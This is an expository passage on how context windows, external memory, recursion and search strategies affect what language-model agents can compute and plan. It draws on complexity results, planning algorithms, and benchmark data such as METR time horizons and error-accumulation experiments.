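Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that results like Li and Wang's do not describe any deployed model. The theorem lets the window grow with the input, so it concerns a family of models, one for each input length. A deployed model has one fixed window. When the text outgrows that window, software called a context manager decides which tokens the model sees next. Cui and colleagues argue that the context manager affects the system's power more than the transformer does.

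Suppose a model with a million-token context window has to check whether two ten-million-digit numbers are identical, and the second number arrives after the first.

With compaction, whatever the model keeps of the first number must fit in the window when the second arrives. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the window has at most about 10^5,000,000 possible contents, far fewer than the 10^10,000,000 or so possible first numbers. By the counting argument from the previous section, the model must give a wrong answer for some pairs. Cui and colleagues prove more generally that a fixed model that relies on summaries has constant space, meaning that its memory doesn't increase with the input. Such a model also can't check palindromes or additions of unlimited length.

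A second kind of context manager keeps the whole text in a queue outside the model. At each step, the model reads the tokens at the front and adds one new token at the back, and the software removes the front token. The queue never grows longer than the input, but the model can cycle through it as many times as necessary. It can compare the two numbers by crossing off one matching digit from each, over many passes, until it finds a mismatch or runs out of digits. Even with a window of two tokens, this system can compute anything that a computer with memory proportional to the length of its input can, a level of power called linear space. It would still fail on a short puzzle that requires an enormous table to solve, because the table wouldn't fit in the queue.

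Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed that limit too with a small change: they let the model write up to two tokens for each one the software removes. The queue can then grow, and the system can run any program, meaning it is Turing-complete. A store of notes that the model can read and rewrite gives it the same power and makes the comparison easy. The model saves the first number as it arrives, then checks the second against it digit by digit, keeping track of its place.

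| What happens to text that doesn't fit | Power of the system | Comparing two numbers of any length |
|---|---|---|
| A summary replaces it | Constant space | Impossible |
| It waits in a queue, and the model writes one token for each one removed | Linear space | Possible, with many trips round the queue |
| It waits in a queue, and the model writes one or two tokens for each one removed | Any program | Possible, with many trips round the queue |
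| It goes into notes that the model can read and rewrite | Any program | Possible in one pass |

The objection is correct about what the theorem covers, but it matters less in practice than "constant space" suggests, because the constant can be very large. Li and Wang's construction implies that a window of a million tokens could support any computation that fits in about a million cells. Summarising becomes a strict limit only when the system needs more information than the window can hold. Coding agents that summarise their context, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can usually also save files and run programs. Cui and colleagues point out that a context manager that can run Python is Turing-complete whatever model is inside it.

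### Recursive models

A model can also divide a task among several windows. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) studies models that can call themselves. The model stores its current context and starts a subtask in an empty window. When the subtask finishes, the software discards its intermediate steps, restores the earlier context and adds the answer. A subtask can start its own subtasks, so many stored contexts may be waiting at once. *Local space* is the length of the longest single context, and *global space* is the total length of all of them.

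If subtasks can be nested to any depth, a model with local space *s* can solve any problem that a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in *s*. If the window grows as a fixed power of the input's length, the model can solve every problem in EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. EXPTIME contains PSPACE, and most specialists believe it is larger.

Using subtasks works because each one can be a very small question about a long computation, such as what cell 12 contained at step 5,000. The answer depends on a few facts about step 4,999, so the model starts subtasks to find those, and so on back to the input. To handle one question, the model needs only the input and two numbers, the cell and the step. Even in a run of a trillion steps, the step number has at most thirteen digits.

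The paused contexts still have to be stored. There may be as many of them as the computation has steps, so the total memory can be enormous even if each window stays small. The model may also answer the same question many times unless it saves the results. If nesting has a fixed limit, recursion does no better than the best method that keeps everything in one context. Recursion also doesn't shorten an input that a subtask has to read in full.

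The same study tested recursion on Go positions on a 4×4 board. A program worked out which player could force a win and recorded its search, and three small, equally sized transformers learned to reproduce these records. One used ordinary chain of thought, one erased finished work as PENCIL does, and one called itself recursively. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if the whole search matched the program's record.

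| Method | Searches of familiar length | Longer searches than in training | Most tokens in view at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 73.4% | 1.0% | 16,356 |
| Erasing finished work | 71.0% | 5.6% | 595 |
| Recursion | 91.8% | 38.5% | 54 |

All three named the winner correctly on more than 96% of positions of familiar length, but a model can often guess the winner without a valid search. When the researchers also required the search to follow the rules, the scores were 81.6%, 90.6% and 96.9%.

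They also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with three billion parameters, to solve logic puzzles by recursion. It solved 98% of the easy puzzles and 95% of the medium ones. On hard puzzles, which it had not seen in training, it got 64% right, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o scored 69.9%, 55.2% and 48.8% on the three levels. But GPT-4o was only prompted, while the smaller model was trained on worked solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recursion. The Go experiment isolates it better because its three models had the same size, data and amount of training.

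### Notes that save repeated work

A model that erases its working has to redo it each time the same subproblem comes up. In *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory*, Sung, Hartmann and Zhou (2026) added an external table to PENCIL where the model can save answers and look them up. They tested it on the knapsack problem, where the goal is to find the most valuable set of items within a weight limit.

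With eight items and a window of 256 tokens, a model with about three million parameters answered 0.1% of problems correctly using ordinary chain of thought. Erasing raised this to 93.4%, and adding the table raised it to 96.3%, so most of the gain in accuracy came from clearing the window. The table mainly improved speed. At ten items, the version with the table took about half as long to answer. But on a route-finding problem whose method has no repeated subproblems to skip, looking up results in the table made the model about three times slower.

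Sung and colleagues state that external memory does not fundamentally change which problems the model can solve, while Cui and colleagues find that it can take a system from constant space to full Turing power. These claims are compatible because they assume different context windows. Sung and colleagues compare their model with one that erases its work but can have as long a window as the problem requires. The notes then store work the model could redo, so losing them only makes the computation take longer. Cui and colleagues assume a fixed window, so the notes may hold information the model cannot recover any other way.

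### Reasoning in short rounds

These experiments used small models and problems with a known procedure. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues, 2025) tested short windows on general-purpose models, using problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. In each round, the model writes several drafts in parallel, up to sixteen. It then summarises them or selects a few to form a short workspace, and starts the next round with only the problem and this workspace. The last round produces a single answer. In a simpler version, the model repeatedly revises one solution.

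The researchers compared the methods by the number of tokens on the path to the final answer, excluding discarded drafts, as a rough measure of waiting time. At about 49,000 such tokens, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 76.9% on the 2024 problems with one long chain of thought, 81.5% with repeated revision and 86.7% with parallel drafts. In another comparison, repeated revision and parallel drafting each reached about 90% with 442,000 tokens in total. Repeated revision produced all of its tokens in sequence, over seventeen rounds, while parallel drafting had only 172,000 on its path, so it saved time without reducing total computation.

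Accuracy depended heavily on what went into the workspace. On the 2025 problems, with the largest thinking budget, o3-mini scored 83.5% when it summarised all the drafts, but 72.1% when the workspace held two drafts picked at random. When the researchers put only wrong drafts in the workspace, accuracy fell sharply. It fell less for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash than for o3-mini, and Gemini seemed better at detecting the mistakes.

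Madaan and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the usual single long chains of thought, and it scored 75.8% on the 2024 problems when it worked in short rounds. Further training that included short rounds raised the score to 80.8%.

Competition problems are a favourable case for short context windows because the model sees the full question again in every round, so a bad summary loses only work from earlier rounds.

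### Whether notes can replace the window

The third premise of the argument was that neither extra computing time nor outside notes can efficiently replace missing memory. The premise is mostly wrong about notes for computations that a model can write out step by step. A model that can save intermediate results and find them again needs only a little of the computation in its context window at a time, and in the experiments this often took fewer tokens than keeping everything there. A shorter window would mainly make such a model write more down. The premise holds better for a model that has only its own summaries, and only when the task depends on more information than a summary can hold.

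However, the theorems establish only that suitable parameters or a suitable prompt exist, which implies little about how a model behaves. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) took a universal machine with 1,857 rules, each of which reads two symbols and writes one or two. They used an automated search to find a prompt that made Meta's Llama 4 apply every rule correctly, so the model could in principle run any program, given a queue outside its window. They then got the same result from untrained networks with random parameters by learning a code that translated the machine's symbols into suitable inputs. A network that can't produce a sensible sentence can therefore have the same theoretical power as a trained model.

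In practice, a model's performance depends on whether it finds the right procedure and carries it out reliably. In the Go, puzzle and knapsack experiments, the researchers supplied the procedure through thousands of worked examples that marked where to erase, call or save. Sung and colleagues still had difficulty teaching their model when to consult its table, and the recursive Go model failed on more than 60% of the longer searches. An agent on an open-ended project has no such examples to copy when it decides what to write down, and one wrong note can mislead it for the rest of the job.

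## How much memory planning needs

An agent that plans far ahead has to find a series of actions that reaches its goal, then keep track of its progress while it carries them out. If it can see the whole situation, it can do both with little memory, though finding the plan may take a very long time. If part of the situation is hidden, the agent also has to remember what it can no longer observe.

### States, actions and a goal

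A planning problem consists of states, actions that turn one state into another, a starting state, and a goal. A plan is a series of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In STRIPS, a notation from the early 1970s, a state is a list of facts that are each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. Driving a pallet from bay 4 to the loading dock, for example, requires the pallet to be in bay 4 and the dock to be free. Afterwards the pallet is at the dock and bay 4 is empty.

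A short list of facts can describe an enormous number of states. One hundred true-or-false facts have 2^100 possible combinations, or about 10^30, but writing down any one of them takes only 100 bits.

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. A polynomial amount of memory is therefore always enough to decide, but the problem is at least as hard as any other in PSPACE. Unless P equals PSPACE, no method can solve every planning problem in polynomial time.

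The proof that little memory is enough uses the same midpoint method as Savitch's route search. With 100 facts, no plan needs more than 2^100 − 1 actions, because a longer one would pass through some state twice. The program therefore has to halve the plan length at most 100 times, and storing three states for each halving takes about 30,000 bits, or less than four kilobytes. But the number of questions can reach 2^10,100, so nobody would use this method in practice.

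Bylander proved that planning is at least as hard as everything else in PSPACE by translating computations into planning problems. The facts describe what each memory cell contains, and each action carries out one step of the program. A plan then exists exactly when the program answers "yes". The result still holds if each action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (2026) that the problem is NP-hard when actions have only one precondition and one postcondition, but that nobody knows whether it is also in NP.

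Bylander also showed that if actions can make facts true but never false, no plan needs more actions than there are facts. So a plan needs to be exponentially long only if it has to keep undoing and redoing earlier steps.

### A million moves and 32 bits

Solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle requires repeatedly undoing earlier moves. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes on the first peg. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With *n* discs, the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 discs take 1,048,575 moves, or about twelve days at one move per second.

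Describing a position takes very little memory. Each disc is on one of three pegs, and the discs on a peg can be in only one order. With 20 discs, that gives 3^20 positions, or about 3.5 billion, which fit into 32 bits. A list of all the moves takes two bits per move, or about 262 kilobytes in total, which is about 65,000 times as much memory as the position takes.

For any even number of discs, the player can follow a short rule instead of the list. On every odd-numbered move, the smallest disc goes to the next peg, in the order first, second, third and back to first. On every even-numbered move, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is. Someone who can see the discs only has to remember the rule and whether the last move involved the smallest disc.

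### Searching with little memory

Most problems have no such rule, so a program has to search for a plan. Suppose ten actions are possible in every state and the shortest plan is ten steps long.

Breadth-first search examines all states one action away, then all states two actions away, and so on. It finds a shortest plan but has to store about 10^10 states. Depth-first search follows one series of actions to the end before it backs up and tries another. It stores only the current path and the untried alternatives along it, or about 100 states. But the programmer has to choose a depth limit in advance. If the limit is too low, the search finds nothing, and if it is too high, the search can waste a lot of time or return a needlessly long plan.

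Korf (1985), in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*, analysed a method that avoids both problems. The program runs a depth-first search to depth one, discards everything, runs another to depth two, and continues until it finds the goal. Repeating the shallower searches adds little work because nearly all the states are at the deepest level, and the program generates those only once.

| Method | States stored | States generated, at most |
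|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | About 10 billion | 11.1 billion |
| Depth-first, with the right limit | About 100 | 11.1 billion |
| Iterative deepening | About 100 | 12.3 billion |

Using a hundred million times less memory than breadth-first search therefore takes about 11% more work. With *b* actions per state, the repetition multiplies the work by about b/(b − 1), so even with two actions per state, the work only doubles.

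Depth-first search saves memory by not recording which states it has visited, but this can make it much slower when a state can be reached in more than one way. Suppose a road passes through 30 towns in a row and divides into two parallel lanes before each town. Breadth-first search marks each town as visited and finishes after visiting 30 towns. Depth-first search may try all 2^30 combinations of lanes, more than a billion.

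Programs can also use a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal. A*, a standard method from 1968, adds the number of actions taken so far to the estimated number remaining, and continues from the state with the lowest total. It stores every state it generates. Korf's IDA* combines the same totals with iterative deepening. It runs a series of depth-first searches, each of which abandons a path as soon as its total exceeds a threshold. The first threshold is the estimate for the starting state, and each later one is the lowest total among the paths the previous search abandoned.

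Korf tested both methods on 100 random positions of the Fifteen Puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 4×4 frame. The heuristic added up how far each tile was from its correct place. A* ran out of memory after storing about 30,000 states and solved none of the puzzles. IDA* solved all of them in the fewest possible moves, which averaged 53. Its median time was 30 minutes on a 1980s computer.

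### What a search loses when it discards states

IDA* keeps almost nothing from one round to the next, so it can repeat a lot of work. Russell pointed out in *Efficient memory-bounded search methods* (1992) that if every state has a different total, each round may add only one new state. IDA* then examines 1 + 2 + … + *k* states where A* would examine *k*. If A* would examine a million states, IDA* examines about 500 billion.

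Russell's own method, SMA*, discards states only when its memory is full. It deletes the least promising state first and keeps an estimate of how good a plan through it could be. Suppose the program has explored 500 states beyond a certain turning and found that no plan through them can take fewer than 60 actions. It can delete the 500 states and store the number 60 at the turning. If every other route later looks longer than 60 actions, the program returns to the turning, but it has to generate the deleted states again to find the way from there.

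SMA* finds a shortest plan whenever its memory can hold every state on such a plan. In Russell's tests on a smaller sliding-tile puzzle, it did no extra work as long as it had more than 32% of the memory that A* used. Below that level, halving the memory multiplied the work by roughly 2.5.

*GONDOR to the Rescue* (Vernik, Tuisov and Shleyfman, 2026) describes a method that discards far more at once. The program marks about one state in a hundred, at random, as an outpost. When memory runs out, it deletes everything except the outposts and continues from them. By the time it reaches the goal, it has lost most of the steps it took, so it searches again between neighbouring outposts to recover them. These searches are short, and the memory is free again by then.

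Vernik and colleagues tried this on 400 planning problems, with a limit of ten minutes each. They gave every method ten heuristics for each type of problem and counted the results of the best one. Cutting the memory sixteenfold, from 8 gigabytes to 512 megabytes, reduced the number of problems that an ordinary search solved from 302 to 285, or about 6%. For GONDOR with a compact record of visited states, the number fell from 308 to 298, or about 3%. When the ordinary search failed, it had often run out of memory within a minute or so. GONDOR ran for much more of the ten minutes before failing.

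### Worlds that are only partly visible

All these methods assume that the program knows exactly which state it is in. A robot in a building, or an agent dealing with other people's computers, usually doesn't. The standard model of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra brought into AI from operations research in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (1998). The agent's observations give only partial information about the state, so its best action may depend on everything it has observed so far.

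An agent can remember the past as a *belief state*, which gives the probability of each possible state given all the observations so far. Suppose a delivery robot has to choose between two lifts at the end of a long corridor, and only one goes to the floor it needs. A display at the entrance briefly shows "left" or "right" and is correct 80% of the time. If it shows "left", the robot's belief in the left lift rises from 50% to 80%. Halfway along, the robot asks a porter, who is also correct 80% of the time. If the porter agrees with the display, the belief rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. If the porter disagrees, it falls back to 50%.

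The other way is a *finite-state controller*, which *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) defines as a fixed set of internal states with two tables. One table gives the action for each combination of internal state and observation, and the other gives the next internal state. With no memory, the robot has to guess, but with a controller that remembers only what the display showed, it picks the right lift 80% of the time. Tracking the exact belief does no better, because the porter's answer never gives the robot a good reason to switch lifts. One bit of memory is therefore enough, however long the corridor is.

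Now suppose the display is always correct but shows 20 directions, one for each of 20 numbered forks, and a single wrong turn ruins the delivery. With *B* bits of memory, the robot can make at most 2^B different journeys, while the display can show 2^20 different lists. If all lists are equally likely, its best chance of success is 2^(B−20). With 20 bits it always succeeds, with 19 it succeeds half the time, and with 10 about once in a thousand deliveries. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) calls the difference between the best result with *B* bits and the best possible result the memory-performance gap, which is one half here for 19 bits.

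If the display stayed on, however, the robot could walk back to it before each fork and read the next direction. It would need to remember only one direction and the number of the fork, but it would have to walk much farther.

Finding a plan also takes more memory when facts are hidden. With 20 unknown facts, the agent could be in any of about a million states. Recording which of them are still possible takes up to a million bits, whereas recording a known state takes 20. In the extreme case, the agent observes nothing and needs a plan that works from every possible starting state. Deciding whether such a plan exists can require memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

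These are worst cases, and an agent needs much less memory when its observations are good. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) considers worlds in which observations give a reasonable amount of information about the state. If the number of steps and the numbers of states, actions and observations are all at most *K*, about (log *K*)² bits are enough for a nearly optimal result. If *K* is a million, that is about 400 bits, ignoring constant factors. A full record of a million observations could take 20 million bits. Nobody has yet proved that the agent needs as many as (log *K*)² bits.

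A tight memory limit can also make planning harder. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) studies agents that don't know which of several environments they are in. For one version of the problem, finding a good controller is in NP if the controller has enough memory states for the number of environments. With fewer states, the problem can belong to a class that is probably harder than NP. Giving an agent more memory can therefore reduce planning time.

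### Storing a plan or working from the situation

An agent that has found a plan can store all of it, or it can store only the goal, take the first action and work out the next one from the state it reaches. If it plans again after every action, each search is shorter than the last. In the example with ten actions per state, the second search is a tenth of the size of the first, the third a hundredth, and so on, so all the searches together take only 11% more computation than planning once. An agent that replans can also cope with surprises that would make a stored plan useless.

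But replanning works only if the agent can tell everything it needs to know from its current situation. The agent might also change its mind partway. If two routes around a lake are equally long, an agent that chooses afresh at every step could turn back several times near the start. A language model is prone to this because its answers vary from one run to the next. It can avoid this by using a single bit of memory to record which route it chose.

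Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this approach for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs. Language models that wrote out the whole solution in one go had been reliable only up to five or six discs. Meyerson and colleagues instead called GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from OpenAI, separately for every move. Each prompt contained the general strategy, the positions of the discs and the previous move, but none of the earlier moves. The model replied with the next move and the new positions.

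A single mistake would have spoiled the result, so the software sampled answers at each step until one was three votes ahead. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these were more often wrong. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. According to the researchers' formula, which treats mistakes as independent, a model that gets 1% of moves wrong would finish without an error about a third of the time with a lead of three votes and 99% of the time with a lead of four. The extra votes take more computing time but don't increase the amount of text the model has to hold in memory.

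The researchers supplied the strategy, so the experiment tested whether a model could carry out a long plan, not whether it could find one.

### Planning with a structured context window

*Planning with Transformers* (Futuhi and Sturtevant, July 2026) tests small models that the researchers trained from scratch to follow planning procedures. Software keeps the full record outside the model in numbered blocks and shows the model one block at a time. The model reads the instruction in that block, writes actions and new instructions, and gives the number of the block it needs next. Futuhi and Sturtevant call this record a structured context window.

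The researchers used three puzzles: BlocksWorld, in which the model rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time; the Pancake puzzle, in which it sorts a stack of pancakes by turning over the top part; and the Tower of Hanoi. For each number of blocks or pancakes, they trained the model on 500 random problems and tested it on 50 new ones. They also tested a version with a stack of instructions, in which the model always takes the top instruction and puts new ones on top, so it doesn't have to work out any block numbers.

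| Task | Largest size | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld, one stack at the start | 40 blocks | 100% |
| BlocksWorld, several stacks at the start | 40 blocks | 99.89% |
| Pancake puzzle | 40 pancakes | 100% |
| Tower of Hanoi, numbered blocks | 15 discs | 92% |
| Tower of Hanoi, stack of instructions | 20 discs | 100% |
| Depth-first search of mazes, stack | 31×31 squares | 449 of 450 searches |

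In the Pancake puzzle and the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt stayed nearly the same size while the full record grew in proportion to the length of the solution. In BlocksWorld, the prompt contained the current arrangement of blocks, so it shrank while the model took the stacks apart and grew again as the model built the new ones.

Most failures in the Tower of Hanoi were arithmetic errors. The 92% figure is for models trained on 95% of the possible instructions. It fell to 41% for models trained on half of them, mainly because they miscalculated the number of the next block. When the researchers handled this arithmetic separately, the model solved every problem.

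In the stack version, the model needs very little of the record. It replaces the instruction to move 20 discs with three: move 19 discs out of the way, move the largest disc, then move the 19 back on top. It breaks down each instruction in the same way. The whole solution involves about 1.57 million instructions, but no more than 39 are waiting on the stack at once. The model never reads the discs' positions, whereas Meyerson and colleagues' model read the positions and had no list of instructions. Either the positions or the list is enough to solve this puzzle, and both take very little memory.

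Futuhi and Sturtevant also gave the maze task to Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model about 778 times the size of theirs. It failed every test, whether it saw one state at a time or the whole record, and usually made its first mistake on the first step. Keeping the prompt short didn't help because the model couldn't carry out the individual steps. The small models had learned those steps from worked examples, and the procedures for BlocksWorld and the Pancake puzzle involve no real search. For BlocksWorld, the model puts all the blocks on the table and builds the new stacks from the bottom up.

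### When planning runs short of memory

The argument's first premise, that long-horizon planning needs memory more than speed, is usually wrong for problems that the agent can see in full. If a language model wrote out the iterative-deepening search described above, using ten tokens for each state, it would need only about a thousand tokens in view at once, a thousandth of a modern context window. But writing all 123 billion tokens of the search would take 38 years at 103 tokens per second, the speed of Claude Fable 5.2. An ordinary program that examines a million states per second would finish in three and a half hours, so a sensible agent would write that program instead.

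Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, found that language models do much better on planning problems when a separate program searches for the plan. When three models, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, wrote BlocksWorld plans directly, accuracy fell to 20% or less at 30 blocks, even though a description of 30 blocks fits easily into any current context window. Gemini was still completely accurate at 100 blocks when it only had to translate the problem into a formal language for a planning program.

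The premise is more plausible when important facts are hidden, but the length of the plan matters much less than the number of facts the agent will need later and can't look up again. The robot needed only one bit in a corridor of any length, while a journey with 20 forks required 20 bits. Being faster couldn't make up for a missing bit. These amounts are very small compared with a context window of a million tokens, but an agent rarely knows in advance which facts it will need, so in practice it has to keep far more than it uses.

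How much an agent has to remember also depends on what it can look up. An agent partway through moving a database can check which tables have been moved, so it doesn't need to remember them. But it can't find out from the database why it rejected the simpler approach on the first day, or what it promised a colleague about the remaining tables. It can record such facts in a comment or a task list, as long as it doesn't mind others reading them.

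## Where long tasks fail in practice

An agent that fails at a long task may have lost a fact it needed, had the fact but not used it, or based all its later work on a small early mistake. A longer context window would help an agent that loses facts, but it would do little for one that ignores its notes or makes calculation errors. Whether present AI systems are limited more by memory than by speed therefore depends partly on which of these failures is common.

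### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. An agent with perfect memory but the same accuracy per step would fail just as often.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, work out how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it drops to a given level *s*. If every step succeeds with the same probability *p*, whatever happened before, the number of steps is

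H = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | About 6,900 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show in a test of single steps, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times longer.

Mistakes are less damaging in most real tasks, because an agent can often notice and repair them. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1% per step, the same as that of an agent with 99.9% accuracy that never checks its work.

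How often the agent checks its work also matters. Take a task of 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy per step. An agent that can test only the finished result, and has to start again whenever the test fails, needs about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps. If it can test its work after every 100 steps and return to the last version that passed, each stretch takes 2.7 attempts on average and the whole task takes about 2,700 steps. The agent only has to keep a copy of the last good version, which can be on disk, so a little memory saves millions of steps.

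To check its work, an agent needs something to compare it against. A coding agent can rerun its tests, but an agent that misread its instructions can only discover this by rereading them, which is impossible if compaction has removed them. Taking several answers and choosing the most common one, as Meyerson and colleagues did for the Tower of Hanoi, removes random errors but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

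### Task length in human hours

The best-known measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals to do most of its tasks, over a hundred in all, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In the notation used here, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

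1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The number *k* sets how steeply the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes this procedure as a logistic regression on the logarithm of human completion time.

| Model | Released | Length of task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
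| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours |

The GPT-5 figure is from METR's page, and the Opus 4.5 figure is from AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher. The other three figures are from a blog post, *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*. METR has enlarged its set of tasks over the years, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

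METR's older tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. An update published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing an article in The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In METR's original study, the doubling time was about seven months.

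The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 human minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

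A one-week horizon refers to how long a task would take a person. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a long task. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. This requires memory, though a log of attempted repairs would contain most of what the agent needs to remember.

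### Steady slips or missing skills

METR checks that its agents had enough tokens to finish, so a shortage of computing steps is unlikely to explain many of the failures. Most failures were probably not random slips at a constant rate either, because on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

If GPT-5 slipped at a constant rate and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, its chance of success would be between 40% and 63% on every task in that range. It would succeed in all six attempts on fewer than 7% of the tasks and fail all six on fewer than 5%. The actual numbers are much larger, which suggests that some tasks contain something GPT-5 could not do at all. It may lack a skill, but an agent would also fail every time on a task that requires more information than it can keep track of.

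METR's comments on newer models suggest that they fail for lack of skill and judgement. When METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it still occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. By November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. In METR's latest tests, however, its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

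Results from ordinary work are also much weaker than the horizons suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the task lengths OpenAI and Google report from their own use with METR-style estimates for the same models. By Naam's numbers, OpenAI's figure at 80% reliability was about 12 minutes and Google's was about 9. The METR-style estimates were 33 and 41 times as long.

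Memory may explain part of this gap. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the people it hires start without any background, like new freelancers. Most jobs rely on earlier conversations and knowledge of a system's history. A larger context window helps an agent that lacks this information only if somebody puts the information into it. But real work is also vaguer and harder to score, and METR found that agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

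### A running total with everything in view

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or hidden information. The model gets a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The dictionary and the earlier answers are in the context window.

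Seven models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, did this task without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per step, which is too high for a model that was almost perfect on the first step. The error rate must therefore have risen as the task went on.

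To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. When the whole history was correct, any loss of accuracy by turn 100 had to come from its length. The smaller models lost accuracy, but three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) remained nearly perfect. When the history contained mistakes, even these large models made more mistakes of their own.

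Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest it comes from training a model to predict how a text is likely to continue, since a list of wrong totals will probably continue with another wrong one. Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that the system removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so each turn started almost from scratch.

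The researchers also read failed runs from other agent tests, which another team had annotated, and looked for similar cases. They estimated that self-conditioning resembled about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% in a simulated web shop, and 48% in a simulated household. These estimates are rough because it is often debatable whether a given step in such tasks was a mistake.

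Another experiment gave each model all the words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six words. With written reasoning, GPT-5 handled 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120. If mistakes are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one mistake in 9,800 steps.

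Written reasoning gives a model somewhere to keep intermediate totals and also increases serial depth. The experiment doesn't separate these two benefits, but it suggests that more computation alone isn't enough. When Gemma 3 12B generated about as many tokens in separate short answers as it would have in reasoning, taking a majority vote of those answers helped much less than reasoning did.

### Running a vending machine

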